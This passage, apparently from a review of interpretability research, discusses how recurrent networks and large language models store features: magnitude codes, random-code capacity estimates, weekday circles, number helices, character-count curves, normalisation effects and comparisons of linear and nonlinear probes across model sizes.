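A rough calculation, not from Csordás and colleagues, helps to judge how tight these widths are. Suppose each of the 270 token-position pairs has a random unit-length direction, and the memory is the sum of the nine directions for the current sequence. To read a position, the decoder takes the dot product of the memory with each of that position's 30 directions and picks the token with the largest result.

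The correct token's dot product is 1 plus its overlaps with the eight other stored tokens. A wrong token's dot product is the sum of its overlaps with all nine stored tokens. In d dimensions, each overlap has mean 0 and variance 1/d, so the margin between the correct token and a wrong one has mean 1 and standard deviation √(17/d). The wrong token has the larger dot product when this margin is negative, and adding up the probability of that for all 29 wrong tokens gives an upper bound on the error rate.

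The bound overestimates the error when several wrong tokens beat the correct one at once. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, avoid this by averaging over the possible readings of the correct token. Their networks have random input weights, and their recurrent weights preserve length and move each stored token to a new, nearly random direction at every step. In simulations with 27 symbols, the error rates matched their theory closely. The third column below applies their method to the repeat task, and the last column assumes errors at different positions are independent.

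| Width | Upper bound on error per token | Estimated error per token | Nine-token sequences read correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 6% |
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 62% |
| 256 | 0.0015 | 0.0013 | 99% |

The trained networks without feedback did far better than this at width 64. Their average accuracy rounded to 100 percent, so even if all their errors fell on nine-token sequences, they must have repeated about 95 percent of those correctly. Training evidently found a much better arrangement than random directions. One possible arrangement gives each position its own seven dimensions, which would use 63 of the 64 and remove interference between positions.

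Counting bits gives a similar comparison. A nine-token sequence in the repeat task contains 44 bits, which is 0.69 bits per dimension at width 64, 0.35 at width 128 and 0.17 at width 256. Frady and colleagues calculate that their random codes can return at most about 0.4 bits per neuron with 27 symbols, and only with many errors. When errors must be rare, their best approximation gives 0.27. A random code should therefore become reliable somewhere between widths 128 and 256.

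The networks without feedback learned a linear code at width 64, where random directions would usually have failed. The networks with feedback still did not keep positions separate at width 256, even though random directions would nearly always have worked there. The number of dimensions alone does not explain either threshold.

### Shrinking scales need a reader that subtracts

The same theory helps explain why feedback matters so much. Frady and colleagues also analyse networks that shrink everything in memory by a constant factor at each step, which leaves the newest token strongest. They measure how readable a token is by its sensitivity, which is the average gap between the correct token's dot product and a wrong one's, divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

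With nine tokens in 64 dimensions and no shrinking, every token has a sensitivity of about 2.7. If each step shrinks the memory to 0.4 times its size, the sensitivity is 7.3 for the newest token, 2.9 for the next, 1.2 for the third and only 0.005 for the oldest. Frady and colleagues conclude that shrinking brings no benefit for a sequence of fixed length. Shrinking helps when inputs arrive indefinitely, because old ones must fade to make room.

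Their decoder reads all the tokens from the same state. A decoder could instead subtract each token before reading the next. If every subtraction is exact, each token in turn becomes the strongest one left and has a sensitivity of at least 7.3. Reaching that level without shrinking or subtraction would take about 480 dimensions.

This estimate still gives each token a new random direction at each position. If a token keeps the same direction, as in a pure magnitude code, repeated tokens cause interference that does not average out. Rounding errors would also limit the benefit. Still, the calculation suggests how width and readout could work together. Combining shrinking scales with subtraction cuts the required width by a factor of about 7.6 in both narrow and wide networks. But at width 512, a code without shrinking already has a sensitivity of 7.5, so the combination can add little. Without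 subtraction, shrinking makes most tokens harder to read at any width.

On this account, the magnitude code should appear only when a network is short of dimensions and able to subtract. This matches the experiment, where the magnitude code was the best explanation only for narrow networks with feedback. Capacity pressure would then be one of two necessary conditions, and the 64-dimensional control shows that capacity pressure alone is not sufficient.

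In *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, Kleyko, Bybee and Huang (2023) decoded related codes by combining decoders from compressed sensing with interference cancellation, a communications technique that subtracts the contribution of other signals. This raised the best reported information rate from 1.20 to 1.40 bits per dimension for smaller sets of code vectors, and from 0.60 to 1.26 for larger ones. These figures don't transfer directly to GRUs, but they support the idea that a vector's usable capacity depends heavily on its decoder.

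### Temporal superposition

Recurrent networks can also have too many features because they must remember the values of one input at many past times, which is known as temporal superposition. *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs* (Sharma, 2025) studies this in a task where the network must reproduce a stream of numbers after a fixed delay. Each past input counts as a separate feature, even though all the inputs enter the network in the same way.

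In a linear recurrent network, a single matrix updates the memory at every step. Sharma finds that the best arrangement in two dimensions is a spiral, in which inputs rotate as they shrink. The shrinking lets old inputs fade from an endless stream. The rotation makes sense because the output is a dot product, which can't separate inputs that lie along the same line. A matrix that only shrank the memory would put every past input on one line, at a scale that depended on its age. This magnitude code is available even in the simplest network.

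Sharma then applies a ReLU to the output while leaving the recurrent part linear. Past inputs that would push the output below zero no longer cause any error on their own, which leaves half of the space free of interference when inputs are very sparse. The network then packs most of the inputs it has to remember into this half, but arranges them differently when inputs are dense. Changing the readout thus changes the best code without changing the number of dimensions.

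This supports the view that readout matters, but it does not reproduce the magnitude code. The networks received no feedback and had little opportunity to subtract one input before reading another. Sharma also suggests that storing one feature at several times may sometimes take less capacity than storing several features at once. If so, a count of features per dimension would not mean the same thing for a sequence as for the toy autoencoders.

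*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) examines a task in which networks store items in sequence and recall them later. The networks change their memory while reading it.

The stored items lie on a torus-shaped surface, and its shape and its position relative to the output weights both change during recall. Reading a memory through fixed output weights can therefore involve reorganising the memory, and a magnitude code simplifies this part of the readout.

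### Feedback, gates and the path of training

Feedback makes subtraction easy in a GRU because the network already has weights that turn a token into its vector. It uses them to write the token, and when the same token returns as input, it can use them again with the sign reversed.

Feedback also makes a linear code harder to use. The network reads and repeats with the same weights, so it has to distinguish returned tokens from new ones to store. Without feedback, it receives a padding token at every step after the input ends, which makes the two phases easy to tell apart. The control therefore changes more than the ability to subtract, and this added difficulty might explain why the networks of width 64 did slightly worse with feedback.

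Gates are another possible cause, because closing them all together may be easier to learn than closing different channels at different positions. But the networks without feedback had the same kind of gates and learned linear codes at width 64, so gates can't be the whole explanation. They might still be necessary, which could only be tested by training networks without gates.

Training may also settle on the first code that works well enough. All five networks of width 64 with feedback reached about 97 percent, although networks without feedback found a nearly perfect linear solution at the same width. One could test this by adding feedback to a network trained without it and continuing the training. If the network kept its linear code and stayed accurate, that would mean networks with feedback learn the magnitude code because training reaches it first.

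Separate subspaces can be hard to learn. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) builds them into a recurrent network by giving each time step its own block of the hidden state. This network solved copying tasks with delays of 100 and 250 steps. An ordinary recurrent network diverged on both. One with length-preserving weights came close to solving the shorter task before its performance worsened, and it never solved the longer one. However, the block design's hidden state grows with sequence length, so both easier training and extra capacity may have contributed to its success.

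### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Varying the number of tokens and positions at a fixed width would change the load without changing the network. The random-code estimate predicts that changing the number of tokens would have a very different effect from changing the number of positions.

| Width | Tokens | Positions | Features per dimension | Upper bound on error per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
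| 64 | 30 | 9 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 10 | 9 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 30 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.005 |
| 256 | 120 | 9 | 4.2 | 0.006 |
| 256 | 30 | 36 | 4.2 | 0.83 |

The second and third rows have the same 90 token-position features. If networks switch codes because they run out of directions, both changes should have the same effect. If interference matters, shortening the sequence should have a much larger effect than the other change.

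The last two rows keep the number of features per dimension constant as the network grows. Interference almost disappears when the added features come from more symbols, but stays about as severe as in the original narrow network when they come from longer sequences. Only the test with longer sequences can therefore show whether a wide network under the same pressure behaves like a narrow one. However, at a ratio of 0.4, the last of 36 tokens would have a scale of about 10⁻¹⁴, far too small for 32-bit numbers to register beside the first. A wide network might then avoid a magnitude code because it lacked precision, even though it was short of dimensions.

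Precision should be tested separately, for example by adding noise to the hidden state during training. For a code without shrinking, Frady and colleagues' theory predicts that noise with a tenth of the variance of the token vectors lowers sensitivity by only about 5 percent. In a magnitude code at width 64, one step of this noise would typically shift a dot product by about 0.04, which is more than the scale of the fifth token. If narrow networks with feedback switched to a linear code under such noise and still solved the task, they could also have used one without the noise.

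Finally, researchers could separate the effect of storage capacity from that of the rest of the network by passing the hidden state of a wide GRU through a 64-dimensional bottleneck once, at the end of the input. The network would keep its neurons and most of its weights but have much less room to store the sequence. They should also measure how many dimensions a network uses. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) does this for small recurrent networks of widths 4 to 32 by finding the fewest dimensions that still reproduce every output. As width increased eightfold, the median rose only from 2 to 3 on a short copying task but from 4 to 17 on a task with a delayed cue, so how much of the extra width a network uses can depend on the task.

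## Curved and circular features in large language models

The recurrent networks that stored tokens by magnitude had at most a few hundred dimensions. Large language models have thousands, yet researchers have found features in them that don't lie along single directions either. Weekdays lie on a circle, numbers on a helix and character counts along a winding curve. If such structure arose only from a shortage of dimensions, it should be rarer in large models. How relevant these cases are to the capacity argument depends on why models learn the shapes and how closely the shapes resemble a magnitude code.

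### The circle of weekdays

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* describes a search for features that need more than one dimension. The researchers trained or borrowed sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped the autoencoders' directions by similarity, and examined the activations that each group could reconstruct. They count a feature as truly multidimensional if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months and twentieth-century years all ranked among the top 28 of 1,000 by this standard, and each formed a circle in calendar order.

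A circle in the activations might play no part in what the model does, so the researchers also tested it with interventions. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144. (GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, so having the circles doesn't guarantee being able to calculate with them.)

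The researchers then fitted a linear map from the activations at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They moved that point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the angle determined which day the model used.

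A circle of weekdays suggests a continuous quantity, with Monday evening between Monday and Tuesday, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found no sign that the model uses the points between days. Earlier work had found that "very late on Monday" shifted the activation slightly towards Tuesday. In the retest, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

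Gupta and colleagues also moved an early layer's activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's later activations and predictions changed little near each day and quickly between days. This could be partly because the vocabulary contains seven weekday names. When the researchers excluded those names from the predictions, the pattern weakened but did not disappear. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

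If the weekday circle is just seven features, exactly one of which is on at a time, pointing to the corners of a heptagon, then it is ordinary superposition, like the pentagon that the toy autoencoders learned. In a regular heptagon, the dot product with Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative for every other day. A threshold of 0.8 therefore identifies Tuesday with no other nonlinear decoding.

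### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of the 10,000 possible problems correctly. The researchers modelled the activation vector for a number *a* as a weighted sum of nine terms: *a* itself, plus a cosine and a sine of *a* for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the resulting curve a generalised helix.

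Each pair of terms works like a clock hand. With period 10, the hand points the same way for 7, 37 and 67, so it gives the last digit. With period 100, the hand goes round once between 0 and 100, so it gives the approximate size. Adding numbers then means adding angles. For 37 + 25, the period-10 hands are at 7 tenths and 5 tenths of a turn. These add up to 12 tenths, which is the same position as 2 tenths and gives 2, the last digit of 62.

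To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers ran a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation vector with the one fitted for the right number. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct answer, and the table gives the largest increase at any layer. The fourth column uses a general-purpose summary of the activation, made from its main directions of variation, with as many terms as the helix. The last column uses powers of a.

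| Task | Whole activation vector | Helix | Main directions of variation | Powers of a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

The helix works very well for addition and subtraction but not for multiplication and division, so the models probably also store other information about numbers. Removing the helix from the activations hurt addition about as much as removing the entire vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect, which shows that nine terms are too few to fit arbitrary data.

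When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads, which move information between tokens, carry the helix for each number to the last token. Middle layers then build the helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers use trigonometric identities but could not isolate that step.

The helix takes up very little of GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional activation vector, and the researchers don't attribute it to a need to save space. A model could also add numbers stored along a single line, but they conjecture that the helix is more accurate. In preliminary tests, GPT-J's linear representation of numbers was so noisy that adding with it would have been considerably less accurate.

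### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the explanation closest to the capacity argument. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, predicts where lines break in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens of varying length, so it must count the characters already on the line, compare that count with the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

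The model represents the character count along a curve rather than a single direction. When the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 percent of their variation. A linear probe still explained 98.5 percent of the variance in the count because the curve advances steadily along one direction while it winds through the others.

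Two interventions show that the model uses this curve. Removing the six dimensions greatly increased the prediction error where the next token was a line break but had little effect elsewhere. In a prompt whose last line contained 42 characters, replacing only the part of the vector in those six dimensions with the average for a different character count changed whether the model broke the line.

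The curve also makes it easy to compare the current count with the line width. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the count so that it aligns with the curve for line width, with a small offset that makes the match strongest when the line is nearly full. If each number were represented along a single direction instead, a dot product would multiply them. With a line width of 50, counts of 40, 50 and 60 would give 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000, with no peak where the two numbers are equal.

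### Why a curve can beat a line or 150 directions

Suppose a model must keep 150 counts apart using activation vectors no longer than 1. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Two circles, one turning ten times as fast | 4 | 0.30 |
| One direction per count | 150 | 1.41 |

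The line uses the fewest dimensions but packs the counts so closely that a little noise makes them hard to tell apart. To match the distance of 0.30, it would have to run from −22 to 22, making some vectors very long. A circle is slightly better because it is longer than the line. The largest gain comes from adding a second circle on which the count moves ten times as fast. Neighbouring counts are far apart on the fast circle, while the slow circle separates counts that fall at the same point on the fast one. The two circles work together like the digits of a number, as do the periods of 10 and 100 in the helix.

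Giving every character count its own direction separates the counts best, but it uses 150 dimensions and makes 41 as different from 42 as from 150. An estimate that is off by one would then be as wrong as an estimate that is off by a hundred. This matters because the model's estimate is rough, and probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count were typically off by about five characters.

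The curve also gives some distant counts similar representations. In the example with two circles, the dot product is 0.96 for neighbouring counts and falls to about zero for counts seven apart, but it rises again to 0.90 for counts 15 apart, where the fast circle has completed a turn. The researchers found a milder version of this rise and fall, which they call ringing, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This form of interference appears whenever many points have to share a few dimensions. The researchers reproduced it by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest.

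### Capacity pressure in a large model

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the curve to limited dimensions. They describe it as the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping different counts distinguishable, and suggest that the model might have used separate directions if its capacity were not constrained. This is the same capacity pressure explanation, applied to a large model.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. The researchers' simulation shows that crowding is enough to produce such curves, but not that it produced this one. A second curve in the same model, which represents the number of characters left on the line, is more informative. The researchers considered only values below 40 for this curve, and two dimensions capture 92 percent of its variation. Fewer values thus go with fewer dimensions in a network of fixed width, as the capacity argument predicts.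 But the two curves also serve different purposes and arise in different layers, and nobody has trained the same model at another width to see whether the curves unfold.

Capacity is also only part of their explanation. A model can rotate a curve but not a single line, so it might use a curve even if it had spare dimensions.

The weekday circle is harder to explain by capacity, because seven directions would take up very little of an activation space with about 4,000 dimensions. The circle may instead come from the training data. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) cites theory and experiments by Karkada and colleagues showing that symmetries in how often words occur together can produce circles. If a text that mentions Tuesday is more likely to mention Wednesday than Saturday, and the same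 pattern holds for each day of the week, the days end up in a ring. Crowding may still contribute, since only the narrow toy autoencoders arranged correlated features in a circle.

These cases show that a network doesn't have to be small to represent features in ways that a single direction can't capture. Lee and colleagues list another example in the much larger Llama 3 70B, which represents the periodic table as a spiral. These findings are consistent with the capacity argument, since a large model may also be short of capacity.

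### A feature can have several dimensions and still be linear

Lee and colleagues count the circles and helices as evidence against the strong linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the toy autoencoders, and others argued in 2024 that a feature can have several dimensions and still be linear. After that discussion, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* separates the hypothesis into two claims, that every feature is one-dimensional and that the activation vector is a sum of features. Circles contradict only the first claim, and the paper accepts that its features are linear in the sense that each occupies a fixed subspace and adds to the others.

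In the number helix, the map from a number a to its activation vector is nonlinear because it involves cosines and sines. But if we treat those cosines and sines as the features, the vector is a weighted sum of them, and we can recover each one with a dot product. Only computing the features is nonlinear, and the definition from Elhage and colleagues allows that.

The magnitude code can also be written as a weighted sum, as the hand-built version showed, but it differs from a circle in what scaling a vector does. Gurnee and colleagues point out that every feature has a strength as well as a value, so a curved feature consists of the curve and all its larger and smaller copies. Multiplying the vector for Tuesday by 0.4 therefore gives a weaker Tuesday, whereas in a magnitude code with a ratio of 0.4, multiplying the vector for "the first token is d" by 0.4 gives the vector for "the second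 token is d".

A decoder can read a circular feature from the right plane without using the vector's length. To read a magnitude code, it has to compare lengths and remove the larger items before it can recover the smaller ones. Finding circles in large models therefore gives little evidence about whether they also contain magnitude codes.

### Black and white, mine and yours

A failed linear probe is weak evidence for either kind of structure. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes predicted a stone's colour poorly but predicted almost perfectly whether it belonged to the player about to move. Lee and colleagues report the near-perfect result for the fourth of the network's seven layers.

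The colours looked nonlinear because a stone's colour is the product of two features, both of which the network can store linearly. Let m be 1 if a stone belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The stone is black exactly when m and t have the same sign, so its colour is the product mt. If the network stores m and t linearly, along separate directions, a linear probe for colour still fails because no weighted sum of the two gives their product.

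This resembles the two-token sequences for which no linear probe could decode the second token from a magnitude code. In Othello, however, changing the features removes the difficulty and gives a simpler description of what the network does. It also makes clear how to intervene, because flipping m should turn an opponent's stone into one's own. For the GRUs, no choice of features found so far allows positions in the narrow networks' code to be edited independently.

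Claude 3.5 Haiku provides the opposite warning. There the linear probe succeeded, although the model did not store the count along a line.

### What normalisation does to scale

Transformers normalise their activations, which affects codes that depend on magnitude. Adler and colleagues note that, in a typical design, each attention head first passes the activation vector through a normalisation step. This step divides the vector by a measure of its overall size, so making the whole vector ten times as long does not change the head's input. Many versions also subtract the average of the coordinates and rescale each coordinate by a learned factor.

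Dividing the memory by its length preserves the relative scales of its tokens. If the token vectors have length one and are at right angles, the memory b + 0.4d + 0.16a has a length of about 1.09. After division, the three tokens have scales of 0.92, 0.37 and 0.15. Each scale after the first is 0.4 times the one before, as it was before division, so a reader can still find the strongest token first.

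Normalisation makes nearby values of a single quantity much harder to distinguish when the quantity is stored as length along a line. If the vector contains nothing else, 41v and 42v become identical, so another component is needed for comparison. If that component is a constant 50 at right angles to v, normalisation turns the count into an angle. Counts 1 and 2 are then 1.1 degrees apart, but 149 and 150 are only 0.1 degrees apart. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a line can cover at most half a turn, wherever it is placed. That leaves an average of about 1.2 degrees between neighbouring counts when there are 150, compared with 17 degrees for the two circles described earlier. This is a further reason for transformers to use curves, independent of how many features they store.

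A magnitude code in a transformer would face a different problem, because normalisation makes its scale depend on everything else in the vector. If the memory above shares the vector with an unrelated feature of size 3 at right angles to the tokens, the vector's length rises to 3.19 and the third token's normalised value falls from 0.15 to 0.05. The ratios between tokens don't change, so comparing tokens still works, but a fixed threshold may fail.

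Normalisation makes magnitude codes less convenient but does not rule them out, partly because a later layer can still subtract what an earlier one wrote. A layer reads the normalised vector but adds its output to the original one. If an earlier layer always writes the first token at a scale of 1, a later layer can identify the token and subtract it at that scale.

### Looking for magnitude codes in transformers

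Some transformer features carry information in their length. The circles in GPT-2 have an "intensity" direction that appears as the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Gupta and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B when they varied how certain a prompt made the day. When the prompt changed from "Always on Monday, never on Tuesday" to an even split between the two days, the activation moved 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre. It stayed on the line from the centre to one day and did not move into the gap between the two days.

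The length represents how strongly the day applies, so it stores information as magnitude. This isn't magnitude-based packing, because only one day occupies the spoke.

The same experiment gives a rough check for packing, although the researchers didn't design it for this. A prompt about two possible days could lead the model to represent both at once. If it stored them in the weekday plane at scales of 1 and 0.4, their sum would point between the two spokes. For neighbouring days, the sum would shift 14 degrees towards the weaker day, or 0.27 of the distance between days. For days two apart, it would shift 0.45 of that distance. The measured offset from the nearest spoke was nearly the same for certain prompts (0.19) and uncertain ones (0.22), so the model does not seem to add the two days together in this plane. It could still store the second day in other dimensions or at another token.

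Position within a sequence would be the most direct comparison with the GRUs, which marked position by scale. In one known transformer case, Yedidia showed that the vectors GPT-2 learned for token positions form a helix instead (cited in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*). However, these vectors are part of the model's input, and GPT-2 doesn't have to compute them or pack several tokens into one of them.

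Attention heads that compute position might be another place to look for curved features. Adler and colleagues ranked heads by how far their output on a given text differs from the output expected from the tokens' average behaviour, and this identified heads that track position. Knowing that a head tracks position isn't enough to tell whether it writes position as a direction, an angle or a length. To find out, one would have to compare the length and direction of its output across positions, and then edit each separately.

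A proper test would also need to make the transformer pack a list into one vector, which it normally doesn't need to do. Researchers could block attention to the original list after a single summary token and require the model to repeat the list from that token's activation. They could then apply the edits from the GRU experiment, preferably with one scale per position for all coordinates. If the magnitude edit worked while edits of separate positions failed, and adding dimensions to the summary reversed this pattern, the capacity argument would have support outside recurrent networks.

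### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Sparse autoencoders never reconstruct a model's activations perfectly, and researchers sometimes call the remaining error "dark matter". If models contain nonlinear codes that researchers haven't identified, some might be hidden in this error. The error isn't random noise, since replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction changes a model's predictions several times as much as adding a random error of the same size.

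In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten features from a sparse dictionary, each active over its own range of character counts, reproduced the whole curve for 150 counts with only slight kinks. Two or three of these features are active at a time, and their relative strengths determine the model's position on the curve. A sparse dictionary can thus describe a curve well, but splitting it into separate features makes it harder to see that they form one simple curve.

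Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tests whether combinations of features explain an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The experiments use one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and an autoencoder with 50,000 features. A second network receives these features and predicts the error, using a linear part and a nonlinear part that multiplies pairs of features. The nonlinear part should capture any error that comes from two features jointly contributing something neither contributes alone.

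The second network reduced the error by 23 percent, but the linear part supplied 95.5 percent of that improvement. A linear correction based on the autoencoder's own features could become part of its decoder, so it provides no evidence about nonlinear codes. The correction probably also compensates for a restriction in the comparison, which limited the autoencoder to its 250 most active features. With that limit, the autoencoder had an error of 0.367, whereas Claflin reports its loss after training as 0.136.

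Training all the parts together reduced the error by 41 percent compared with an autoencoder alone. But about a third of the combined system's 496 million parameters belong to the added parts, and Claflin does not compare the system with a plain autoencoder of the same size. The nonlinear part again adds little. By the paper's measure, the linear part alone brought the model's predictions 50.9 percent closer to the original ones, and with both parts the figure was 51.9 percent.

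Claflin also tested whether changing the strength of one nonlinear combination affected the model's behaviour. The effect on the model's word choices depended jointly on how formal and how emotional the words were (p = 0.027). This combination was the most responsive of 7,500. Later layers of the model are nonlinear, so they could produce such an interaction from features stored along ordinary directions. A combination such as "formal and emotional" could also have its own direction.

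Better decoders shrink the remainder without assuming that the model writes features nonlinearly, as the matching-pursuit autoencoder did for Qwen3-4B. Autoencoder scores in general also call for caution, because Shi and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Before treating the remainder as a sign of nonlinear packing, researchers should compare the nonlinear autoencoder with a plain one that has the same number of parameters and active features. Any advantage that products of features still gave would then be worth explaining.

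## Comparisons between smaller and larger models

If capacity pressure leads language models to pack features nonlinearly, a wider model should store a larger share of its features linearly, unless it also stores many more features. Researchers can check this by running the same test on small and large models from the same family. Some studies have found that linear probes work better on larger models, but few check whether the smaller models store the same information in a nonlinear form.

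### Truth directions in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on simple true and false statements. One dataset contained statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and another used "smaller" instead. In the 7B model, the activations grouped by surface details, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones within each dataset, but in opposite directions, so a probe trained on the "larger" statements would label true "smaller" statements as false and false ones as true. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated in the same direction in both datasets.

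Probes trained on one topic were also better at classifying statements on other topics in the larger models. To test whether the models used the directions these probes found, Marks and Tegmark added them to the activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary and subtracted them for true ones. In the table, 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model treated a false statement as true with the same confidence it had for true statements, or the reverse.

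| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Larger and smaller | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

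The second method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. On statements about cities, it worked at least as well on the 13B model as on the 70B model. The smaller model therefore had a usable truth direction, and the apparent effect of size depends on how researchers look for that direction.

Logistic regression improved far more with model size. Marks and Tegmark explain that this method tilts its direction away from other features that overlap with truth. If those features overlap less in the larger model, the direction would need to tilt less, which would be consistent with less interference, but they didn't measure the overlaps. All their probes were linear, so the study suggests that larger models have a more general truth direction but not that smaller models store truth nonlinearly.

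*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly reports that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the general truth direction became more consistent as models became more capable.

### Nonlinear probes gain little

If small models represented truth nonlinearly and large models represented it as a linear direction, a nonlinear probe should outperform a linear one only on the small models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares the two kinds of probe on 13 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3 families. Its metric is the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. With a million labelled examples, replacing the linear probe with an MLP changed this probability by an average of −0.003, −0.004 and −0.001 for MLPs with 16, 64 and 256 hidden neurons, respectively. The spread was only about 0.01, so any trend with model size would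 have to be small.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that MLP probes for truth did worse than the best linear probes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) tested how well probes could read an English word's dictionary form and its inflection (such as plural or past tense). It compared probes by selectivity, which discounts accuracy a probe could get by memorising. In most models and layers, linear probes were at least as selective as MLPs.

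Turkish was an exception. In several model families the MLP was more selective, especially for dictionary forms. A model has the same width whichever language it processes, so width alone can't explain this difference. Turkish words take many more forms than English ones, so there may be more to store, but the models were probably also trained on much less Turkish.

These comparisons would miss some nonlinear codes, as the MLP probe did in the narrow GRUs with feedback. A small gap between the two probes is good evidence against codes that a small MLP can decode in one pass, but weaker evidence against magnitude-based packing, where the later items are hard for both probes to decode. Truth is only one feature, and a model could store it linearly while packing less useful features some other way.

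### Gaps that close because accuracy reaches 100 percent

The accuracy gap between a linear probe and an MLP can shrink as models get larger, even if nothing about the representation changes. Suppose the linear probe and the MLP score 80 and 90 percent on a small model, and 98 and 99 percent on a large one. The gap falls from 10 points to one, but the MLP makes half as many errors as the linear probe in both cases.

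*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared how accurately probes could read a word's last letter with how often the model itself picked the right letter. The gap was 0.424 in the smallest models and 0.013 in the largest, but this trend disappeared when the comparison used log-odds, which correct for accuracies bunching up near 100 percent. When the task was to find the letter before a given one, the gap grew with model size, though that trend did not survive a correction for the number of tests. The paper did not compare linear and nonlinear probes, but such a comparison could go wrong in the same way.

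### When a linear probe fails on a small model

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, looked for a grammaticality direction in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, using the same difference-of-averages probe as Marks and Tegmark. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a wide range of these models, and it also worked on many kinds of grammatical error it was not trained on.

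All 25 models gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than matched ungrammatical ones more often than chance. Even the smallest must therefore have some information about grammar, so a linear probe failing on one of these models would not mean the information was missing.

Nonlinear storage could cause such a failure, but a simpler possibility is that a small model uses one direction for agreement errors and another for word-order errors. A single averaged direction would then work poorly even though every feature was linear. Fitting a separate linear probe for each kind of error would test this. If those probes also failed and a nonlinear one succeeded, the case for nonlinear storage would be much stronger.

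### More width doesn't guarantee more room

All these comparisons assume that larger models are under less capacity pressure, which may be false. Elhage and colleagues' wider toy autoencoders learned more features, so they were no less crowded than the narrower ones.

Parameters also grow much faster than width. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, calculate that parameter count grows roughly as the 2.5th power of width in the Chinchilla family of language models, so a model with ten times as many parameters is only about 2.5 times as wide. The difference is even smaller in LLaMA-2, where the 70B model has vectors of 8,192 dimensions and the 7B model has vectors of 4,096.

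If the number of stored features grew in proportion to parameters, a model with ten times the parameters and 2.5 times the width would have about four times as many features per dimension, so crowding in this sense would increase with size. But the number of features active at once matters more. With random feature directions, typical interference is proportional to the square root of the ratio of active features to width. The 2.5-fold increase in width would therefore reduce interference by 37 percent if the number of active features stayed the same, but would leave it unchanged if that number also grew 2.5-fold.

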